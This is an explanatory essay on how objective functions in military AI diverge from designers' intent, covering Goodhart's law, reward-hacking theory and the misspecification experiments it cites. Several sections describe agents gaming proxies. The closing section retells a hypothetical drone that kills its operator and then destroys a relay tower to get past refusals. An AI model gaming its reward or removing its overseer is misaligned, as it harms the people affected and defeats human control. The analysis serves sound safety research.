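# Objective Functions in Military AI and How They Diverge from the Designer's Intent

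## What an objective function is and what it stands in for

An objective function is a mathematical expression that scores a machine-learning system's performance as a single number, which training tries to maximize or minimize. Armed forces use or are developing such systems to find vehicles in aerial images, fly aircraft and rank possible targets for a human to approve. The intended goal is the outcome people want from the system, for instance finding the missile launchers and leaving civilian trucks alone. It includes limits that nobody thought to write down. The system is trained on a proxy objective, a measurable number that someone chose to stand in for the intended goal.

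An objective function can diverge from its designer's intent even when nothing in the system malfunctions. The system can score very well and still do something its designer would have forbidden, had the designer thought of it. If it picks targets or steers a weapon, people may die as a result.

### How training works

A trained model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the pixels of a photograph, it might return the probability that the photograph shows a launcher. When training starts, the parameters are more or less random and the model's answers are useless. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes training as gradually adjusting the parameters to improve the value of the objective function.

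Where the designer has examples with known answers, the objective is usually a loss function, a measure of error that training tries to minimise. Its standard form is an average:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here θ (theta) stands for all the parameters and n for the number of examples. x_i is the i-th example, such as one photograph of a vehicle, and y_i is the label a person gave it, "launcher" or "truck". f_θ(x_i) is the model's answer for that photograph with its current parameters, and ℓ is the penalty for giving that answer when the label is y_i. Adding up the penalties and multiplying by 1/n gives their average, L. The computer works out which small change to each parameter would lower L, makes the changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. Anything the designer cares about that doesn't affect the examples, the labels or the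 penalty therefore has no effect on the parameters.

The choice of ℓ can greatly change which estimate is best. Suppose a model must give one estimate of how long a supply convoy takes, and five past convoys took 10, 11, 12, 13 and 54 hours. The best estimate is the mean, 20 hours, if the penalty is the squared error, but the median, 12 hours, if the penalty is the absolute error. A quartermaster would plan quite differently for a 20-hour convoy than for a 12-hour one.

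An objective function can also be a stand-in for purely technical reasons, regardless of its military use. A designer may want to minimise the number of mistakes, but a tiny change to one parameter usually changes none of the model's answers, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust the parameter. Engineers therefore minimise something smoother, such as a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the right label.

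Many tasks have no right answer to attach to every moment. Nobody can label the correct turn for a fighter aircraft at each tenth of a second, although anyone can see afterwards who won. For such tasks designers use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, collects rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, set out the usual ingredients: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, a starting state, and a reward function that gives a number for each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

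$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

J is the score of the policy π (pi). At step t the world is in state s_t, the agent takes action a_t, and R(s_t, a_t) is the reward. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the random outcomes that could occur while the agent follows that policy. The discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and below 1, and each reward is multiplied by it once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. A reward of 100 that lies 40 steps ahead is worth about 67 now if γ is 0.99, and about 1.5 if γ is 0.9. With the lower value, a policy that takes a reward of 2 immediately and gives up the 100 scores higher than one that waits. Whoever picks γ is therefore deciding how much weight the system should give to later rewards.

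The words "loss" and "reward" differ mainly in sign. Rudner and Toner call the various terms roughly equivalent, with the reward function as the one that designers want to maximise. Both kinds of objective put everything on a single scale, so a gain in one place can offset a loss in another. Suppose the designer of a simulated air battle gives 10 points for each enemy aircraft shot down and deducts 5 for each friendly aircraft lost. Trading aircraft one for one then scores 5 points each time, so a policy that seeks out such trades beats one that keeps every aircraft at home and scores nothing. The designer may never have meant to endorse those trades. A hard constraint, by contrast, is a limit the system may not cross, however many points it could gain by doing so.

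In practice the sum has many terms, even when a robot only has to walk. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (2025) describes a walking robot whose builders combined seven terms in one reward: forward speed, turning speed, steadiness of the body, foot clearance, collision avoidance, smoothness and low motor effort. They had to balance the weights carefully, and designers of such rewards typically find the weights through laborious trial and error.

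### Three levels of specification

Rudner and Toner distinguish three things that people often conflate when they talk about a system's "goal". The ideal specification is a hypothetical complete description of what the designer wants. The design specification is the objective the designer builds into the system. The revealed specification is what the system actually does in use.

Their example is a robot that moves a mug. Ideally, it puts the mug in the right place in reasonable time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification might be an expression that rewards the robot for keeping some distance from other objects and penalizes it for slowness and for a wrong final position. This expression doesn't measure breakage directly. It uses distance from other objects as a proxy, which probably works quite well until the robot has to put the mug on a crowded shelf. What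 the robot does then is the revealed specification, and it may be the first sign that the expression was incomplete.

Rudner and Toner give several reasons why a good design specification is hard to find. Simple equations describe complicated surroundings poorly. A system has trouble learning even a simple objective if success comes only after a long run of decisions. It will also meet situations that the designer did not foresee, particularly when it operates at a scale beyond human experience. All of these problems are serious in war, where an enemy is also trying to create situations the designer did not foresee.

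Labels can create a gap between the designer's intent and the training objective as easily as rewards can. Amazon once built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired. The company wanted to find strong candidates, but the tool was trained to find candidates who resembled past hires, and it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Similarly, when a target-recognition model learns from intelligence analysts' labels, training pushes it to reproduce their judgments of what counts as a launcher, including their habits and mistakes.

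*When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a paper on diffusion models (the technique behind many image generators), points out that a proxy can be accurately estimated and successfully optimised and still miss what the user wants. Better prediction does not close this kind of gap. The target may have left something out, the designer may have combined competing aims badly, or the user's wishes may have changed since. Changed wishes are perhaps the most worrying cause for a military reader, because what a commander wants on the third day of an operation often differs from what anyone wanted during development.

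Mechergui and Sreedharan turn the idea into a formal test by describing a person's expectations as a list of conditions on how often the agent should visit certain states, for example "never enter this one". The person picks a reward function that they believe will lead to behaviour meeting every condition. The reward is misspecified if even one policy that is optimal for the agent breaks a condition. This strictness seems right because several policies may tie for the best score, and if one of them is a disaster, the reward gives no reason to expect training to arrive at a different one.

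In the simplest case, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. A supervisor who confuses the two will reward pressing the wrong one. No reward function that the supervisor would accept as correct would lead the agent to the safe state. The supervisor wants the right outcome but is mistaken about which switch produces it. Similarly, a planner might wrongly believe that only military traffic uses a certain road, and so reward hits on anything that moves along it. Thinking harder about what they want would not correct that belief.

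### Commander's intent

Armies have long dealt with a human version of this problem. A commander cannot be everywhere, plans fail, and subordinates have to act on orders written for a situation that no longer exists. The U.S. Army's doctrine on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), holds that no plan can account for every possibility. It addresses this with the commander's intent, a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired end state. The intent lets subordinates achieve that result without further orders, even when events depart from the plan, and sets limits on their initiative.

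The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1 Warfighting* divides every mission into a task and the reason behind it. It gives the reason priority because the task can become obsolete when the situation changes, while the intent still holds. Its example is an order to control a bridge to prevent the enemy from escaping across the river. Suppose the enemy finds a ford two kilometres upstream. A lieutenant who understood the order would move troops to the ford. But if a designer had written the task as a reward function that gives one point for every minute friendly forces hold the bridge, the highest-scoring policy would be to keep the troops there while the enemy crosses at the ford.

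The designer could reward something closer to the purpose, such as the number of enemy soldiers who fail to cross. This is better, but it still doesn't fully capture the purpose. Soldiers who surrender on the near bank also fail to cross, and so do soldiers whom the system kills after they surrender. The lieutenant can work out which of these outcomes the commander would accept by drawing on training, law, shared experience and some idea of what the war is about. The Marine Corps can ask for statements of intent that are as short as possible because the reader can fill in what they leave out, but a reward function has no reader with that background knowledge.

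A reward function is also like a mission order, which under the Army's doctrine emphasises the results to attain and leaves the method to the subordinate. This freedom over method makes both useful, but it also lets a badly stated result do damage, because the agent can find methods nobody had in mind.

Researchers disagree about whether intent can carry over to machines. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the U.S. National Defense University, holds that current military systems are optimised for effect and cannot yet accurately interpret intent. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In 2020, R. J. Bunker answered "yes and no" to the question of whether commander's intent applies to machines, and in *Meaningful Human Command* they change that answer to "yes".

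Their case rests on a fictional story. A driverless vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to surgery, under orders to favour concealment and to consult the commander before any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%, the radio fails, and the vehicle goes ahead. The commander approves when the message arrives. Hepworth and colleagues read this as the kind of disciplined initiative that doctrine prescribes. They may be right, but they wrote the story and could decide what the commander would have wanted. A vehicle with too small a penalty for exceeding the 5% limit without consulting would have taken the same detour, and would also fail to consult when it mattered. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that a real system would need the intent in a form a machine can act on, so someone would still have to write a design specification.

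Unlike a vehicle detector, a language model can take in a statement of intent in ordinary words. This reduces the difference between the objective and the designer's intent but does not remove it, because developers train language models on objectives too, and a model that can paraphrase an order correctly may still act on it badly.

### Two detectors

An objective can settle a lot without anyone noticing. In an invented example, an aircraft photographs 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers and 980 are civilian trucks. Detector A flags nothing. Detector B flags 18 launchers and 49 trucks, for a total of 67 vehicles, and misses 2 launchers.

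| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found, of 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Trucks wrongly flagged, of 980 | 0 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 94.9% |
| Share of flags that are right | no flags | 27% |
| Cost if a miss costs 10 and a false flag 1 | 200 | 69 |
| Cost if a miss costs 10 and a false flag 50 | 200 | 2,470 |

Detector A has the higher accuracy, meaning it classifies a larger share of all vehicles correctly, but it is useless. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, and when 98% of the vehicles are trucks, a detector that calls everything a truck is wrong only 2% of the time. A team that used accuracy alone to choose between the two detectors would pick A.

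The obvious repair is to give the two kinds of mistake different penalties. If a missed launcher counts for 10 points and a false flag for 1, A's 20 misses total 200, while B's 2 misses and 49 false flags total 69, so B is better. If a false flag counts for 50 instead, B's total rises to 2,470 while A's stays at 200, so A is better, even though neither detector has changed. B finds 18 more launchers than A but wrongly flags 49 trucks, so B is the better choice whenever a miss is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false flag.

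The costs also decide how much evidence a flag requires. Say the model gives a vehicle a probability p of being a launcher. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false flag. Flagging is cheaper once p exceeds

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false flag}}{\text{cost of a false flag} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

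If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed launcher, the system should flag a vehicle when the probability that it is a launcher reaches 1/11, or about 9%. At that threshold, the vehicle is ten times as likely to be a civilian truck. Raising the false-alarm penalty to 50 raises the threshold to 50/60, or about 83%.

Whether a 9% threshold is appropriate depends on what happens after a flag. If an analyst takes a minute to check the image, a false flag does little harm and 9% may even be too high. If the flag launches a missile, 83% may be far too low. The weights therefore express a military judgement about what a surviving launcher can do and a moral judgement about the people in the trucks. The data cannot supply either judgement. A designer who uses plain accuracy instead still makes both, because accuracy gives a miss and a false flag equal weight. The Marine Corps manual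 says that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation", but here two constants in a training script express the judgement, and they were quite possibly written by someone who never learned what the flags would be for.

Even well-chosen weights fit only the conditions their author had in mind. If B is moved to a province where 2 vehicles in 1,000 are launchers, and it still finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of trucks, it will flag about 50 trucks per 1,000 vehicles, and only about 3.5% of its flags will be right. With a penalty of 10 for each missed launcher and 1 for each wrongly flagged truck, B's total is about 52 per 1,000 vehicles, compared with 20 for the detector that never flags anything.

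### Four kinds of failure

Rudner and Toner point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm for unrelated reasons. When a military system does harm, then, the objective may not be at fault, and blaming "the AI" doesn't identify what failed. Four kinds of failure need to be distinguished, because each has a different remedy.

- A wrong objective: training worked, but the number it improved was a poor stand-in for the goal, as when a team selects for accuracy and gets Detector A.
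- A right objective wrongly learned: the costs were what the commander would want, but the system picked up a rule that served only in training, such as "launchers are the vehicles parked on sand".
- A perception or data error: the system worked from something false or out of date, such as a decoy, a blurred picture or a batch of wrong labels.
- A human error: a person misread, misused or wrongly approved what the system produced, or gave it the wrong coordinates.

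All of these are human errors in a loose sense, because people write objectives and label data. The last class covers only mistakes by people who operate the system or act on its output.

A rough way to classify a failure is to score the system's action by its own objective, using the true facts. If the score is high but the commander finds the action unacceptable, the objective was wrong. If the score is low, the next step is to check the inputs and labels. Errors there suggest a data problem, and if there are none, the learning was probably faulty. If the output was sound and the harm came afterwards, the fault lies with the people who used it. Investigators need the objective, the inputs and the logs to do this, and outsiders rarely have any of them.

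Without those records, the same conduct can fit several classes. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a white paper that argues such weapons cannot be reliably controlled, Colijn and Podar (2025) imagine a surveillance drone that is meant to track enemy movements but starts following aid convoys. They classify this as goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on a right goal pursues a wrong one in new conditions. That could be the cause, but the drone's classifier could also be confusing aid trucks with army trucks, or its objective could have given credit for tracking anything that moved in a column. The scenario does not include enough detail to decide.

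Hepworth and colleagues give a gentler example, in which a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant around. The soldiers might well take this for affection. In the story, the vehicle does it because a quirk in its reward function gives extra weight to familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers would see the same behavior if the reward function were sound but the vehicle had learned a bad habit in training.

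*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists three reasons why an agent pursuing a goal may still depart from the best way of reaching it: training stopped too early, the agent was balancing several goals, or its model of the surroundings was wrong. Stopping too early is a failure of learning. A bad balance between goals usually goes back to the weights, and so to the objective. A faulty model of the surroundings may come from bad data, or from a world that has changed since the designers collected the data. Colijn and Podar treat this last problem separately, as degradation, and give the example of an army that changes its uniforms during a long war. Under the four headings here, it is a data error. Detector B's trouble in the province with two launchers is also a data error if nobody at headquarters knew how few launchers there were, but a human error if they knew and sent it anyway.

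## Why optimising a proxy can defeat the goal

People usually pick a proxy because it went up when things went well in the cases they have seen. Training then favours any behaviour that raises the number, including behaviour that never appeared in those cases. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975, observing that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law in a shorter form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

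*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can defeat the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper's examples include school tests and wind speed. The military examples below are invented, apart from the decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine.

### Failures that need no enemy

In the regressional form, selecting for a high score also selects for error. Suppose software scores suspected command posts, and each score M is the post's true military value G plus a random error:

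$$M = G + \text{error}$$

The posts at the top of the list rank there partly because they matter and partly because their errors happened to be large and positive. If values and errors follow bell curves of the same width, and the errors average zero, a post that scores 40 points above average is worth only about 20 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with every inexact measure. The effect is fairly harmless, because the top post is still the best bet and an analyst can reduce all the scores by the right fraction. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, suggests that this is the easiest form of the problem to overcome.

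In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a proxy depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. Errors with a long tail, whose probability falls slowly as their size increases, make the strong form more likely. For example, a sensor might be slightly off on most images but give a school bus an enormous score once in a thousand. A list of ten sites will probably contain no such mistake, but a list of ten thousand will contain about ten, all ranked at the top.

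The extremal form appears when optimisation moves a system outside the range where anyone has observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, radar might detect drones less often the lower they fly, but all the evidence might come from flights between 100 and 300 metres. A designer who rewards low flight may get a policy that flies the drone at 5 metres, where it could hit power lines or be shot by soldiers with rifles. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two possible causes. The designer's formula may be too simple, and accurate enough only in the middle of the range, or the relationship itself may change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to foresee than the regressional one because the behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

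The causal form occurs when a system changes the measure without changing the goal. Quiet districts produce few reports of attacks, so an army might score its patrol-planning software on the number of reports. The software can lower that number by keeping patrols out of violent districts, since patrols can't report ambushes in places they never go. This can happen even if the army was right that reports tracked violence when patrols went everywhere, because the software changes where they go. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned reward functions for language models, gives a civilian example. Informative answers tend to be long, so the learned reward may give credit for length, and optimising it then produces longer answers that are no better.

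### Decoys and the adversarial form

In the adversarial form, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. Many civilian designers can treat this as a side issue, but military designers can't, because an enemy has a strong incentive to learn which signals a sensor or scoring rule responds to and then produce those signals.

Decoys are the oldest way for an enemy to exploit a proxy. During NATO's air campaign of 1999, Yugoslav forces in Kosovo set out dummy tanks and guns, and some of them drew bombs. The number of real vehicles the pilots had destroyed was still disputed after the war. In Ukraine, both armies have used wooden or inflatable copies of equipment such as rocket launchers and air-defence systems. Russia also sends cheap decoy drones along with its attack drones so that the defenders waste interceptors on them. Totals for either war are suspect because both the side that places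 a decoy and the side that hits one have reasons to misreport it. Most of these decoys were meant to fool people and conventional sensors, so they show that an enemy can exploit a proxy cheaply but don't measure how badly this affects a learned objective.

In the earlier example, detector B raised 18 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, so 27% of its flags were correct. Suppose the enemy adds 60 plywood launchers and B flags 54 of them. B now raises 121 flags, of which about 15% are correct. If the enemy also hides the real launchers under truck canvas, so that B finds only 6, the share falls to 5.5%. B would still get the same results on its original test photographs.

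Ranking vehicles by a detector's score makes the problem worse, because it can favour decoys over real launchers. A real launcher has to carry and fire missiles, and its crew wants to hide it. A decoy only has to look like a launcher, so its builder can put all the effort into the features the detector responds to, and the decoy may well score higher than a real launcher. An army that fires its 20 missiles at the 20 highest-scoring vehicles might then hit no launchers.

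Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of an opponent who knows the scoring rule:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

M_R is the attacker's score for a site, G_R is the site's true value to the attacker, and X is the error in the score. G_A is what the enemy gains if the attacker strikes the site, for instance because the building is empty, or because it is beside a clinic and civilian deaths would reduce support for the attacker. The enemy has its own score, M_A, and favours sites where it is high. If the error averages zero and is independent of G_A, then M_A is uncorrelated with the enemy's gain across all sites. But the attacker strikes only sites with a high M_R, where the error tends to be positive, and among those sites a high M_A tends to go with a high gain for the enemy. The enemy therefore puts what it would like to see bombed where the attacker's score is likely to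 be too high, which makes the attacker more likely to strike it.

Testing before deployment is least likely to catch this form of failure. A team can measure ordinary errors on photographs it has kept aside, but not errors on decoys that an enemy will build only after seeing what the system attacks. The team should retrain on photographs of captured decoys, but the enemy then changes them.

The opponent can also be on one's own side. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A headquarters that rates drone crews by the number of launchers they report destroyed gives them a reason to count doubtful hits. If those reports become the labels for the next model, it is trained on the exaggerated counts. In machine learning research, "adversarial" can also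 refer to the trained system itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left that case out because its models were too weak to manipulate their own reward, and cautioned against extrapolating its results to stronger ones.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

A designer might accept that a proxy is incomplete and still hope that improving it never makes things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this hope is justified. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

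$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

J_1 and J_2 are a policy's expected total reward under two different reward functions. The two functions are unhackable if switching from one policy to another never raises J_1 while lowering J_2.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. The owner prefers the latter, so the proxy is hackable with respect to the owner's goal. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is safe. The robot can still neglect the kitchen, but no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

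The second proxy stops being safe once the robot may act at random, even though neither reward changes. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner and scores 0.5 on the proxy. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 to the owner and scores 1 on the proxy. The proxy therefore gives the higher score to the policy that is worth less to the owner.

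Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is very general. Their main theorem applies to any set of policies with room for small adjustments in every direction, such as the set of all policies that may act at random. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A useful but imperfect proxy can therefore be hacked.

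A policy's score is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward there multiplied by how often the policy goes there, with later visits discounted. The score is therefore a linear function of these visit frequencies, so it increases fastest in one fixed direction. If that direction differs between the proxy and the intended reward, some small change in the visit frequencies raises the proxy score and lowers the intended one. Such a change is always available when the policies allow the frequencies to vary in every direction.

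The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It assumes almost nothing about how the world responds to the agent, except that every state is reachable. The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that hardly ever act at random, because both sets contain enough variation among policies.

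Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that for any finite list of policies and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a copy of the true reward's ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in that proof and repaired it by adding the condition that the visit counts of the listed policies must not all lie on one line. An army that lets a drone choose among ten approved search patterns is thus in a better position than one that lets it fly as it likes. But the theorem only shows that an unhackable proxy exists, and the designer still has to find it without having the true reward written down.

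The 2026 paper also extends the argument to simulators, which matters for any military agent trained in one. It calls a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real world. On large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly. Even on a finite set, the conditions that guarantee a safe reward do not guarantee a safe simulator. A designer could therefore write a perfect reward and still get a policy that loses in the air after winning in the simulator. More encouragingly, the paper identifies a planning horizon within which an approximate version of safety holds.

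All of this describes what could go wrong. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts disagreements between the proxy and the goal that training would practically never run into. For example, a policy might score terribly on a patrol planner's reward but happen to end the war peacefully. The definition counts that policy against the reward, even though it is not a practical concern.

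### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a stronger result for one common flaw, where the machine's objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so once they are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another. The machine keeps improving its objective for as long as it can.

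A minimal example is a patrol that divides 10 hours between searching for enemy fighters (a hours) and checking the identity of the people it finds (b hours). Both activities have diminishing returns, and the true value is √a + √b. The objective includes only searching, so the proxy is √a.

| Hours searching, a | Hours checking, b | Proxy, √a | True value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
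| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises throughout the table, while the true value rises at first and then falls. At 2 hours of searching, a little more searching adds value about twice as fast as the lost checking removes it. At 9 hours, the lost checking removes three times as much value as the extra searching adds. The true value falls by 0.47 between 5 and 9 hours, and by another 0.84 in the last hour alone. A commander who tried the system for a week and saw searching rise from 2 hours to 5 would have been right to call it an improvement, but the data would have given no warning that further increases would lower the true value.

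Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every attribute the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level, which here means no identity checks. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large, however the machine optimises. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, as happens, for example, when returns diminish in the right way. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The patrol does not meet the second condition because checking time cannot fall below zero hours. Optimising the proxy still does harm, but the true value cannot drop below 3.16.

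Whether the patrol's behaviour counts as reward hacking depends on the baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition than that of Skalse and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some existing base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. If patrols used to search for about 2 hours, extending the search to 10 hours is hacking because the value falls from 4.24 to 3.16. Extending it to 8 hours is not hacking because the value is again 4.24, although 5 hours would have been better.

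Designers can sometimes meet the looser standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy repaired with feedback is not hackable in this sense. I think this standard is closer to what a procurement officer would want to know, which is whether the system does worse than the practice it replaces.

### Nine flawed proxies

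Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early experimental test. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane shoots at enemies. They trained agents on each proxy, scored them on the true reward, and repeated this with more capable agents. The more capable agents usually had larger neural networks, with between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

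The proxies had three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy includes the right concerns in the wrong proportions, such as a convoy planner that gives too little weight to fuel use. A proxy with an ontological error uses the wrong measure for the intended concept, such as counting vehicles destroyed to measure the enemy's ability to fight. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area, such as counting civilian harm only where there are cameras.

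| Flaw | Proxies tried | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clearest example is a car joining a motorway. The true goal includes a short average journey time, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the motorway kept their speed. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck there. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, so a team extrapolating from the smaller networks' results would not have predicted it.

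Pan and colleagues also found that in most cases the proxy was strongly and positively correlated with the true reward, yet reward hacking still occurred. A contractor who shows that a targeting score correlates with mission success has therefore not shown that the score is safe to optimise.

The researchers chose both the proxies and the true rewards, so five failures out of nine does not show how often proxies fail in general. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment. The agent failed because it reduced the risk but spent too much on insulin, and many patients would prefer the proxy as the objective. The count of five may also be too low, because the researchers counted a misweighted Riverraid proxy as harmless even though training longer on it lowered the true reward.

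The other Riverraid proxy rewarded agents for keeping the plane alive while shooting as little as possible. More capable agents survived longer and so scored more game points, the true reward. But a few found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it survived without doing anything.

Later evidence of the same pattern comes mostly from language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys many cases.

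### Goal misgeneralization

Everything so far assumes that the system pursues the objective its designer wrote. In goal misgeneralization, the system has learned to pursue a different objective that happened to coincide with the written one in training.

A search drone might be trained with a reward for reaching a missile launcher and nothing for reaching anything else. If the launchers in every training area stand at the end of a dirt track, flying to the launcher and flying to the end of the track earn the same reward, so the training scores cannot show which of the two the drone has learned. Over farmland, where the tracks end at farmhouses, a drone that has learned to fly to the end of the track will go to the wrong place. This differs from plain incompetence, because the drone still flies well and avoids the power lines.

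Specification gaming is a different failure. Suppose the same drone earns a point for every minute that a launcher is in view of its camera. It might circle one launcher all day while five others set up nearby. It would then score very well on its objective, whereas the drone at the farmhouse scores nothing. A better reward would fix the circling but not the error at the farmhouse, which calls for training areas where launchers and tracks do not always appear together.

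Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. That grouping is too loose for anyone who has to repair a system, although the distinction between the two problems blurs when the reward is itself a trained model. Such a reward can be accurate on the examples people labelled and wrong elsewhere. The objective itself has then misgeneralized, and the system may pursue it faithfully.

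### How large the harm is

None of the theorems gives a number for a particular system, and a small change to the patrol example shows how much depends on facts outside them. If the 10 hours and the proxy stay the same but the value of checking is the natural logarithm of b instead of its square root, the true value is 3.85 at 5 hours of searching, 0.84 at 9.9 hours and −1.44 at 9.99 hours, and it keeps falling without limit as the checks approach zero. The schedule and the proxy are almost the same as before. The only difference is how bad it is to check nobody, which a commander has to judge because optimisation theory cannot determine it.

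Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that theoretical work often compares a system with the best possible one, even though a system can fall short of the best and still be useful. They propose two other reference points. The first is the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. The second, much lower, is the value of a world whose course is unrelated to human preferences, roughly a world without the improvements people have made to it. The further a system moves things from the first value towards the second, the greater the harm. A robot that knocks over a vase does almost no harm on this scale. If the first value is the original patrol's starting value of 4.24 and the second is zero, dropping all identity checks goes about a quarter of the way. Zero is an arbitrary choice here, and an analysis of a real district would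 have to justify its choice.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three researchers, argues that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. It then proves that, under certain conditions, this stops being true for a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. To make such an objective safe, the designer would have to supply more information about what people want than is practical. Limiting the agent's capability can avoid catastrophe and still give good results, which is consistent with the smaller networks merging onto the motorway.

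It is doubtful how far this carries over to weapons. Their agent knows its environment well enough to find the best policy for its objective, and no target detector has nearly that much knowledge. They also assume that simple or random behaviour is safe and that danger comes only from competence. That holds for an untrained robot that just falls over, but an armed drone that fires at random kills people. Making the drone less capable could therefore remove one danger and add another.

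## Scenarios and stories, including the drone that turns on its operator

The best-known military example of a proxy defeating its goal is a story about a drone, though the events in it never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it in May 2023 at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) wrote up the talk for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

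Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

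News outlets around the world repeated this as fact at the start of June, including Vice in *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* (2023), a headline it soon had to change. On 2 June an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation, according to Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, real or simulated, but added that it would not need to run the experiment to see that this was a "plausible outcome".

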